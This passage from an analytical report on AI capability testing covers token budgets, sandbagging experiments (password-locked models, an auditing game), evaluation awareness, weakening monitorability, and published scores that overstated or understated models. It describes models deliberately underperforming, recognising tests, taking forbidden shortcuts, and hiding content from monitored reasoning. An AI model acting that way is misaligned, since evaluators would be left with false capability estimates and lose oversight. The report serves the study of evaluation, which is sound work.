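The evidence that the error is growing is weaker for individual models. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours with the larger budget, a sixfold increase, compared with a sevenfold increase for the best models. The underestimate caused by the cap grew a great deal in hours but much less in proportion.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently. On four of six benchmarks, newer models also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they solved, which by itself would make a cap less harmful. This reduction was smaller and less regular than the other gains. According to AISI, newer models did worse than the ones they replaced on about 10% to 30% of tasks.

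The error from allowing too few attempts may be shrinking. On all five benchmarks outside hacking, newer models gained less than older ones when McFadyen and colleagues split the budget among separate runs. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run on the same total budget. A tester who allows many short attempts could therefore still underestimate a new model.

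### When the tests become too easy

A larger budget can help a model solve nearly every task, which leaves testers few failures from which to judge where its ability ends. For example, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tests had too few long tasks to narrow that range.

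Longer tasks bring further uncertainty because paying people to complete them is expensive, so testers often have to estimate the human time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual differences between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10%. The token budget is a more serious problem in this respect, since it changed both the horizons and the apparent speed of progress in AISI's hacking tests.

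Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues took up these difficulties in METR's report of November 20, 2026, along with the rapid growth of the abilities that matter for AI research. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR added longer tasks and found that the best models can now finish work that would take a person about a week. The length of the tasks they can handle is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

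METR also added tasks that require judgment and that software can't grade. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff graded the designs and found none good enough to use, although the best model came close. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

The elicitation gap is harder to measure on these tasks too. A tester can give a model 999 submissions at a hacking task because checking a flag takes almost no effort. When an expert has to read every answer, the tester can allow only a few attempts and can't easily tell the model which ones were good. A low score on a judgment task may mean that the model is weak or that testers made only a modest effort to draw out its ability, and testers currently have few ways to tell which.

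### Choosing a realistic budget

A developer could object that this standard is impossible to meet because there is always another prompt, tool or larger budget to try. Every report would then to some degree understate what its model can do. METR's review of ways to measure capability quotes an example from Kapoor and colleagues. AlphaCode, an early programming system, solved close to 0% of its problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. If a score can keep rising with spending, reaching the highest score may take more money than anyone would pay.

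The objection is right that no test can try every way of eliciting a capability, but a tester doesn't need the highest score anyone could ever reach. The tester can name a user or attacker, work out what that person could spend and do, and test up to that point. In terms of the definition above, this means choosing the list L before measuring the gap. AISI's protocol suggests considering whether an attacker has the technical skill to improve the setup, enough subject knowledge to write good prompts and judge the answers, and access to computing power.

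A realistic test for a customer usually uses the product as sold, with its default settings and perhaps one or two attempts. That customer would learn little from a test with 50 million tokens and hundreds of submissions. For a criminal group, testers should allow paid access, public tools and many attempts, but perhaps not unlimited ones, since failed break-ins may alert the people defending a network. For a government's hackers, testers should also allow custom software and, if the hackers might obtain the model's weights, fine-tuning.

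Token budgets that sound extreme may also be cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, the developer in the invented case could have run all 100 tasks with the same limit for about $1,000. Repeating every task several times for several models costs more, but a company deciding whether its model is dangerous can easily afford a few thousand dollars, and so can many criminals.

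Irregular has proposed choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is tiny, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to attempts that fail anyway. In the March tests, AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their harder tasks and suggested using the lowest point as a guide to how much testers should spend.

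The level of spending with the lowest cost per success is a sensible target for someone who wants many similar successes, such as a company with a long list of software bugs to fix. It can be too low for an attacker who cares about one target. Suppose each attempt costs $10 and succeeds 1% of the time. Each success then costs $1,000 on average, which is too expensive for routine work but a bargain for someone who expects to steal millions. METR describes a more general approach, which is to find the level of spending that maximizes the value of the result minus its cost for the person in question. For dangerous capabilities, testers would have to guess that value, and they should guess high if a successful attack would do great harm.

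Any budget chosen this way goes out of date. As the price of tokens falls, the same criminal can run longer attempts for $1,000, so a regulator who relies on last year's test may underestimate what that criminal can do now.

Smaller tests may eventually replace some of the larger ones. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs, cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next. Their full evaluation used five runs at each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would be able to solve, so testers still need the long runs to find that out.

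In Variant A, where nobody tried a larger budget, the developer could truthfully tell customers to expect the model to solve about 12% of such tasks if they give it one attempt and 2.5 million tokens. But the test gives the developer no basis for telling a regulator what the model could do for a criminal willing to spend $10 on each attempt.

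## When a model underperforms on purpose

A bigger budget or a better scaffold raises a score only if the model uses it. In Variant E of the invented case, the model solves 12 of 100 hacking tasks because it underperforms on purpose, and it might well solve 12 again with 50 million tokens per attempt. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and they also use the word for testers who get a low score on purpose.

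The phrase "on purpose" needs care because nobody can observe a model's intentions. Testers can observe conditional underperformance, meaning that a model does worse under certain conditions even though those conditions don't make the task harder. Most experiments don't test whether this underperformance is the result of a strategy.

### Who lowers the score

A developer who suspects that a model is a capable hacker can get a low score on purpose by testing it with a small budget and a bare scaffold. The model plays no part in this. Unlike the developer in Variant B, who got a high score and hid it, this developer has no high score to hide. It is dishonest to present the result as a real attempt to find the model's limit. A tester who keeps a low cap to make results comparable and tells readers so, as AISI does, is not sandbagging.

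A developer can also train the model to score low when tested, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official checks. An outside laboratory might then run a thorough evaluation and publish an honest report with a misleading score. The developer is the dishonest party, even if it didn't write any of the report.

In Variant E, the model underperforms without its developer's knowledge. This could happen by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability with a superficial method and only hides it. They also suggest that training a model to stop refusing openly might teach it to fail quietly instead. A more worrying possibility is that a model recognizes a test, works out that a high score would bring restrictions, and deliberately does badly to avoid them. In either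 case no person has lied, unless the developer finds out and leaves the report uncorrected. How the law treats a developer who ignored warning signs depends on the legal rules about knowledge and recklessness.

With ordinary weak elicitation, nobody wants the score to be low. The tester ran out of time or didn't know a better method.

| Case | Why the score is low | Who is dishonest | Would a larger budget raise it? |
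|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weak elicitation | The tester did too little | Nobody | Often |
| Weak testing on purpose | The tester chose conditions that keep the score down | The developer | Often |
| Training to score low | The developer taught the model to fail under test | The developer, but not an outside tester | Perhaps not |
| Underperformance unknown to the developer | A training accident, or the model's own strategy | No person | Perhaps not |

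A regulator who suspects weak testing, deliberate or not, can have someone repeat the test properly. If the score was low because the model underperformed on purpose, a repeat may give the same result, so testers need methods that work despite the underperformance.

### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

To test methods for uncovering hidden abilities, researchers need models with known hidden abilities. They usually make them by password-locking, which means training a model to do badly unless its input contains a particular trigger. They can then measure what the model can really do with the password and see how close someone without it gets.

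In *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues tested ways to recover models' hidden abilities. They used ordinary password-locked models and a second type they designed to resist elicitation more strongly. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone recovered the hidden ability of both types. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability of the more resistant type. Combining techniques tended to help, but the researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

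Prompts that work on a multiple-choice test may therefore fail on the longer tasks that matter most for hacking. The researchers also knew that each model had hidden abilities, which a real tester would not know.

### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, set up a contest to find out whether testers could identify sandbagging models. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them underperformed unless given a password, Cedar on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking tasks. The red team made both by training a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family to imitate a much smaller one. The other three models were benign, but the red team gave two of them harmless quirks to confuse the testers.

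A blue team of similar size then had to say which models were sandbagging and on which of five tests: reasoning, programming, hacking, expert science questions and tic-tac-toe. It had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal signals. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Throughout, it could compare them with one small model it knew was benign. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and 50% or less for every benign model.

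| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

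The blue team judged one model out of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The rules rewarded confidence, so the team's percentages were probably more extreme than its real beliefs. But its written verdict after the first phase was just as wrong: "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar."

Black-box methods, which use only what a model writes and does, did worst. Cedar copied the small model's mistakes so closely that the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Benign models also raised suspicion. An automated reviewer treated Baobab's score of almost exactly 50% on the science questions as a possible sign of deliberate underperformance. Yew was a copy of the trusted small model with extra layers that did nothing, but the blue team expected more of a model that size and grew suspicious when it repeated commands that had already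 failed.

Prompting misled the blue team too. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including some, such as Bible verses, that should not have helped a benign model. Many of the prompts raised benign models' scores at least as much as sandbaggers' scores. An 8-point improvement on the hacking tasks correctly pointed to Oak, but many other improvements were false alarms. Attempts to get the models to reveal that they were sandbagging also failed.

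Examining the models' internal signals worked better. The blue team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish a model's signals when it played an honest character from its signals when it played a dishonest one. The probes' readings were clearly higher for Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed completely on Oak. The blue team couldn't tell how far to trust the probes, so it largely set them aside, although no other method had pointed to Cedar.

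In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct solution from the relevant test. Cedar's scores rose sharply and the team changed its verdict. It had no time to do the same for Oak on the hacking tasks, so it trained Oak on reasoning and programming examples instead, saw no improvement in hacking and wrongly cleared the model. When Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on a hacking solution, its score rose by about 35 points. Training the models to stop refusing requests had no such effect on either sandbagger.

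False alarms remained a problem even with the best method. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted small model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. Nearly every model became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe after seeing one game, because the opponent always played the same moves. The gain from training is also a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Training raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so much of the gain from training probably came from teaching Oak something or from ordinary elicitation.

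Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. This is sensible advice for estimating dangerous capabilities, because a regulator who wants to know what a model could do for a skilled attacker can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low. But AISI's summary of the research, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, gives a reason to keep trying to detect sandbagging: a model that does it may be deceptive in other ways. AISI adds that the training may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where testers would struggle to write a perfect example.

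The experiment had only ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate a detection rate. In an earlier trial game with five simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers from transcripts alone and accused no benign model. How well the methods work therefore depends heavily on how hard someone has worked to defeat them. The locked models may also be a poor guide to sandbagging that arises on its own. Training may undo a password lock more easily than a strategy the model has worked out itself. The lock may also be harder to spot, because a model trained to fail doesn't need to reason about failing, whereas a scheming model might write down its plan.

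### Prompted, trained and spontaneous sandbagging

Both experiments show that a model can hide an ability after someone has trained it to. Models could also sometimes sandbag when prompted, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's December 2025 Frontier AI Trends Report. The summary says there was no evidence yet that models tried to do so spontaneously. Taylor and colleagues also cite work in which models schemed strategically, though in scenarios researchers constructed for the purpose.

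None of this is evidence that a model on the market has lowered its own scores. But the statement that nobody had seen spontaneous sandbagging is a year old and covers models much weaker than today's. Developers still treat the risk as open. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses "diffuse sandbagging" as a threat and judges that catastrophic harm from it is "likely to be mitigated". The report lists as a limitation that Anthropic's models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

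To sandbag strategically without being caught, a model would have to recognize the test, be disposed to do badly on it and leave no obvious trace. There is little evidence about the disposition, but much more has accumulated in 2026 about the other two conditions.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. It sometimes appears in a model's written reasoning. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, noted while reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. Chow also reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months. The research came from Neo Research, which also found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6, as Constantin (2026) wrote in *Chinese AI models are learning to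 detect safety tests*.

On December 2, 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is true, let alone acting on that conclusion.

In its November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs that the model acted on its awareness of being tested. It used tools that read the model's internal signals, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure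 the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because the 43% figure doesn't show whether the model would behave better or worse in ordinary use.

Both figures come from tests of behavior, not ability, but they bear on how to read a low capability score. Treating such a score as a sign of weakness assumes that the model would do no better outside the test. A model that can't distinguish a test from real work can't adjust its effort to the difference. If it can tell them apart, the assumption needs its own evidence. Testers then have reason to trust a low score less even if they have never caught the model sandbagging, but this doubt doesn't apply to a high score.

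Making tests more realistic helps only partly. A tester can disguise a test of behavior as routine office work, but a capture-the-flag task is plainly an exercise.

Knowing about a test does not always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models trying to look safe would be expected to do better there. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse.

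*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line added, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The Fable 5.2 result is consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's, despite seeming at first to contradict it, because the added line also told the model what was being measured. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. It is still relevant to Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

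Neither experiment measured ability, but together they suggest that what a model thinks a test is for can matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. This is a concern for people who test dangerous capabilities, because the purpose of a set of hacking tasks is easy to guess.

Testers have also been able to check for sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning. In 2025, AISI thought that a truly deceptive model would probably have to reason about when and how to sandbag, and might therefore be easier to catch than the locked models in its game. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

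A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the results. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without instructions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less when they learned that a monitor was watching.

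Deciding to fail a test takes far less thought than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem. A model could plausibly make that decision without writing down its reasoning, so the absence of a plan in the transcript is weaker evidence of good faith than it was a year ago.

### What "we found no sandbagging" means

Suppose the developer in Variant E checks for sandbagging, misses it and writes, "We found no sandbagging." That statement is true, but many readers will wrongly infer that there was no sandbagging, much as they take a low score to be the limit of what a model can do. After phase one of the auditing game, the blue team could have truthfully written that it had found no convincing evidence against Cedar.

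How informative a clean result is depends on how often the check catches models that are sandbagging. Suppose one model in ten sandbags and the check never flags a benign one. If the check catches half of all sandbaggers, a clean result lowers the chance that the tested model is sandbagging from 10% to about 5%. If it catches 95% of them, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If it can't catch any, the chance stays at 10%, but the developer can still report that it found no sandbagging.

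A developer can estimate the catch rate by trying the check on models it has trained to underperform, but a handful of models is too few for a reliable estimate. A check that catches only 40% of sandbaggers has about a one-in-six chance of catching both models in a test of two.

AISI has given a good example of the wording required in its work on a different problem, models cheating on its evaluations. It built an automated monitor to find cases of cheating and tested the monitor against examples staff had identified by hand to see how many it missed. AISI then described its counts as lower bounds on the amount of cheating.

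Another approach is to argue that the model could not have sandbagged successfully. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can work out its own circumstances and get around oversight. The researchers argue that a model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully, and they made that case for the Gemini models of the time. This is a stronger claim than "we found none" because it doesn't depend on detecting sandbagging. But it assumes that a low score proves inability, so it needs good elicitation as much as any other argument. It is also harder to make for a model that considers in 96% of runs whether it is being evaluated.

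The developer in Variant E could truthfully write: "We read a sample of transcripts and fine-tuned the model on one correct solution to a hacking task. Its score rose from 12 to 14. The same training restored the hidden ability of two models that we had trained to underperform. We do not know whether it would work on a model that underperforms for other reasons." Readers would then know which checks the developer ran and what those checks could have caught. If the training had raised the score to 45, the developer should report that figure, even if it can't tell whether the model had been sandbagging or had learned from the example.

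Outside testers often can't make such a strong statement. Fine-tuning and probes need access to the model's inner workings, which AISI says developers often don't grant. Without it, testers have to rely on transcripts and prompts, the methods that led the blue team to clear Cedar. Testers without this access who report finding no sandbagging should also say that they could not train the model or examine its internal signals.

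## Published reports whose conclusions went beyond their tests

The published errors that outsiders have traced had more ordinary causes than sandbagging. Testers left out tools, used an old model, or tested a version that customers could not get. The company cases below are mostly from 2024 and 2025 and involve models that are long out of date, but they remain useful because someone else tested the same or a closely related model and got a very different score.

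### Meta's hacking tests

In April 2024, Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests, alongside its Llama 3 models. Models had to attack programs of about 100 lines, each with a deliberate flaw. In the buffer overflow tests, the program reserves a fixed amount of memory for the user's input, and a longer input can overwrite the value stored next to that memory. A model scored 0.5 for changing that value and 1 for changing it to what the task required. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05, and most models scored zero. Meta's researchers concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

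Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, objected that the test had been unrealistically hard. Each model got the program's source code in a single prompt and had to reply with only the attack string, without writing out its reasoning or running the program. Glazunov and Brand let the models write out their reasoning and gave them a tool for browsing the code, Python for calculations, a debugger for watching the program run and an automatic check on each answer. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

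| GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tests | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 1 | 0.05 |
| Google's repeat of Meta's prompt | 1 | 0.02 |
| Google's repeat of Meta's prompt | 20 | 0.20 |
| Google's setup with tools | 1 | 0.71 |
| Google's setup with tools | 10 | 1.00 |

Most of the rise from 5% to 100% came from the new setup, since 20 attempts with Meta's prompt reached a score of only 0.20 and never fully solved a task. The tools did little for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.21 after 20 attempts with them and 0.19 without. Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with tools, then 0.72 when the researchers added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

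The retest at first made the improvement look too large on a harder group of memory tests. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76 after 20 attempts, but Glazunov and Brand had also installed a more sensitive crash detector, which by itself doubled the single-attempt score to 0.32. They then noticed that many of the programs had an unintended weakness that made them easy to crash. With that weakness removed, the tools raised the 20-attempt score from 0.32 to 0.55.

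A reader of Meta's paper would have wrongly believed that GPT-4 Turbo could hardly ever exploit a simple buffer overflow. Meta was wrong to base its broader conclusion about danger on a test that couldn't support it, though the conclusion may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand thought that models needed substantial progress before they could matter much to working security researchers. A test program always has a bug that the attacker reaches in the same way, whereas much of the work on real software is deciding where to look. Google's retest included no Llama model, so it doesn't show how much Meta had underestimated its own models.

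The following month, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta (2024) acknowledged in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* that Google had improved the results with tools and a scaffold, and said they planned to explore both. But they reported new scores from the same bare prompts. They also argued that finding real vulnerabilities takes many steps and feedback from analysis tools, which they considered beyond current models. GPT-4 Turbo had just used a debugger in this way, though only on very small programs.

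The same paper describes a new test in which Llama 3 models tried to carry out the stages of a ransomware attack on their own. In 85 runs, they never succeeded in exploiting a vulnerability. The researchers noted that an attacker who put more effort into prompts, fine-tuning or a scaffold might do better, but they still rated the risk of autonomous attacks as low because of the model's "very limited assessed capabilities". In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the main paper on the models, Meta reported that Llama 3 did no better than traditional tools on the capture-the-flag challenges. Meta doesn't mention the bare prompts in that sentence. A reader who saw only the main paper was in much the same position as the customers in Variant D, who received a summary that omitted the token cap.

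Meta also tested whether Llama 3 helped people hack. Sixty-two volunteers, half of them security experts, spent an hour on one challenge without the model and an hour on another with it. The novices completed 22% more stages with the model and spent about nine minutes less on each. Results varied so much between people that the improvement could have been due to chance, and Wan and colleagues called the benefit "negligible". But the study could detect only large effects, as they acknowledged, so it couldn't distinguish a negligible benefit from a moderate one.

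### Anthropic's research engineering score

Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a test on four tasks from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, such as making machine-learning code run faster. A score of 0 matches the solution the model is given at the start, and 1 matches a human expert's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24, which Anthropic described as "well below human performance". Anthropic used the result as part of its evidence that the model could not greatly accelerate AI research.

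Anthropic scored the previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.21 on these tasks, but METR had already obtained 0.51 with the same model. The difference between the two testers' scores for that model was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. A reader of the system card would have thought that Anthropic's best model could get about a quarter of the way from the starting solution to the expert's, when METR had got an older model halfway.

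Weak elicitation may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic had modified the tasks, and the card warns that differences in infrastructure, which Anthropic hoped to reduce, made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's. This warning is honest, but it doesn't tell readers that METR's score was more than twice as high. The card also lists Anthropic's elicitation techniques, which included tools, worked examples, external memory and prompts that staff had refined by studying failures. The list sounds thorough, but it doesn't show how well the techniques worked. METR's score for the older model would have given readers a point of comparison.

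An error of this size could have affected Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic relied on the model's failure at software tasks that take a person two to eight hours to rule out the dangerous level of ability. The model solved 23% of a set of difficult programming tasks, against a threshold of 50%. On a data-cleaning task, it succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%, against a threshold of 20%. METR's score for the older model was about 2.4 times Anthropic's. If weak elicitation had lowered these two results by the same factor, the model would have scored about 56% and 32% with better elicitation, above both thresholds. Nobody has shown that weak elicitation lowered them that much, and Anthropic might have elicited those abilities better.

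Weak elicitation can also lead a tester to skip the most informative tests. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet easy and medium hacking challenges and planned to run the hardest ones only if it did well. The model solved 4 of the 13 medium challenges, so Anthropic didn't run the hardest. Anthropic allowed up to 30 attempts on most challenges, which makes a serious underestimate less likely in this case. If a tester allowed only one attempt, a model might never reach the tests that would reveal its ability.

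The number of attempts allowed can also change a research score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, but got about 0.72 when it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

Anthropic's more recent reports have changed what outsiders can check. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 organizes its AI research results around difficult programming tasks and an in-house set that includes writing a compiler and training a language model. RE-Bench no longer has its own heading. The in-house tasks are less likely to have leaked into training data, but outsiders can't easily repeat them, whereas METR could repeat RE-Bench.

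Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological risks as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", a level of dangerous ability defined by the company. A company that assumes a model has the ability doesn't rely on a low score to justify weaker safeguards, but it still needs good elicitation to find out whether the model has reached the next level.

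### Scores with no stated link to the conclusion

A broader criticism of the companies' reports is that they often don't explain why the results show a model to be safe, even if the scores are right. OpenAI's 2025 report on o3 gave results from four biology tests. The model matched or beat human experts on three, and OpenAI judged the fourth test to be close to its useful limit. The company still concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for high biological risk, without saying which results would have led it to a different conclusion. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge, with no human scores for comparison.

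Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet does better by giving thresholds for several tests. On a series of virology tasks, a score below 50% would have counted as evidence that the model lacked the dangerous level of ability, and a score above 80% as evidence that it had it. The model scored 69.7%, so the result was inconclusive. In a trial of planning a biological attack, Anthropic staff averaged 57% with the model's help and 27% without it, against a threshold of 80%. One person scored 91%. Anthropic also decided that a set of laboratory questions had become so easy that they could no longer rule anything out.

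Anthropic concluded from these mixed results that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the level that would require stronger safeguards. It also warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need them. To its credit, Anthropic let readers see that the decision was not clear-cut. But it didn't explain in the card how it weighed the tests against one another, so an outsider can't work out how much higher the scores would have had to be to reverse the decision.

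Companies can reasonably defend some of this secrecy, since a detailed account of a biological weapons test could help an attacker. Anthropic says it withholds certain thresholds and results from the public and shares its full assessment with outside testing partners. This defense is much weaker for tests of programming or AI research.

METR drew a more modest conclusion in 2024. It reported that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini had not outperformed the best public models it had tested, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". Readers can see how the models did without mistaking the result for their limit.

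### Academic papers and out-of-date models

Academic papers can give a similarly false impression when researchers test one model and draw conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, looked for this problem in 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, mostly in medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. Their database search for publications from January 2022 to April 2026 returned 112,303 candidates. A language model selected the relevant papers, extracted details from their titles and abstracts, and read 4,766 papers in full. The researchers checked its judgments against a sample they had coded themselves.

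The strongest model tested in each paper was compared with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The comparison used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. On the same scale, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later.

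The size of the lag is much less certain than its existence. Only 18% of the full texts state when the researchers ran their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median distance was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median was 3.52. That figure doesn't depend on an assumed date, but researchers who report their test dates may also choose models more carefully.

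These distances reflect which model the researchers chose, not how well they drew out its abilities. The audit's main finding on elicitation is that readers usually can't tell how well it was done. Of 524 full texts about models with a reasoning mode, 111 (21.2%) disclose whether it was on. Only 5.6% of full texts about models that can use tools disclose whether the model had access to any.

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. In an invented example from Gringras and Salahshoor, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, on medical cases without enabling reasoning, tools or web search. Their abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads the headline may dismiss a much stronger system that the researchers didn't test.

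None of this shows that a particular paper reached the wrong conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the studies with newer models, which might fail the same tasks. They also found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions had used models further behind the best available, which one might expect if old models were causing much of the pessimism. The audit is good evidence that abstracts claim more than their tests can support, but it can't be used to estimate how many of those claims are false.

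### Scores that customers could not reproduce

A company can get a higher score by testing a stronger version of a model than customers receive. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when no other model had passed 2%. A company executive said at the launch that the score required aggressive computing settings. Epoch AI, the research group that developed the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

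Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems, since the benchmark had grown, but did not accuse it of misreporting. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure close to Epoch's. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on another benchmark in December, said that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee explained that the company had optimized the public model for speed and everyday use. A customer who had read only the headline figure would have expected more than twice the performance that Epoch found.

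The dispute also raised a question of independence, because OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only after the December announcement. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to. But readers would have wanted to know about the funding and access when deciding how much to trust the 25% score.

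Meta's Llama 4 drew a similar complaint in April 2025. Meta announced a score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The announcement acknowledged that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which Meta had tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the version that developers could download, it ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer, and it changed its rules.

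The o3 and Llama 4 announcements each included a truthful qualification, but a buyer had to understand it to avoid being misled. In the Llama 4 announcement, "experimental" could easily suggest an early copy of the product rather than a different model. The high-scoring versions were not for sale, so a buyer could not have obtained them by spending more.

In other cases, customers can get the higher score if they pay for it. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it published scores from single attempts next to higher scores that took many attempts. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a forum post about the launch, reports that on two science and mathematics benchmarks, the model produced 256 answers to each question and a separate scoring model picked the best. A customer would have to pay for roughly 256 times as much output and would also need a way to choose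 between the answers. Publishing both scores shows buyers what they would get from a single attempt, provided that nobody quotes the higher one alone.

### Scores inflated by cheating

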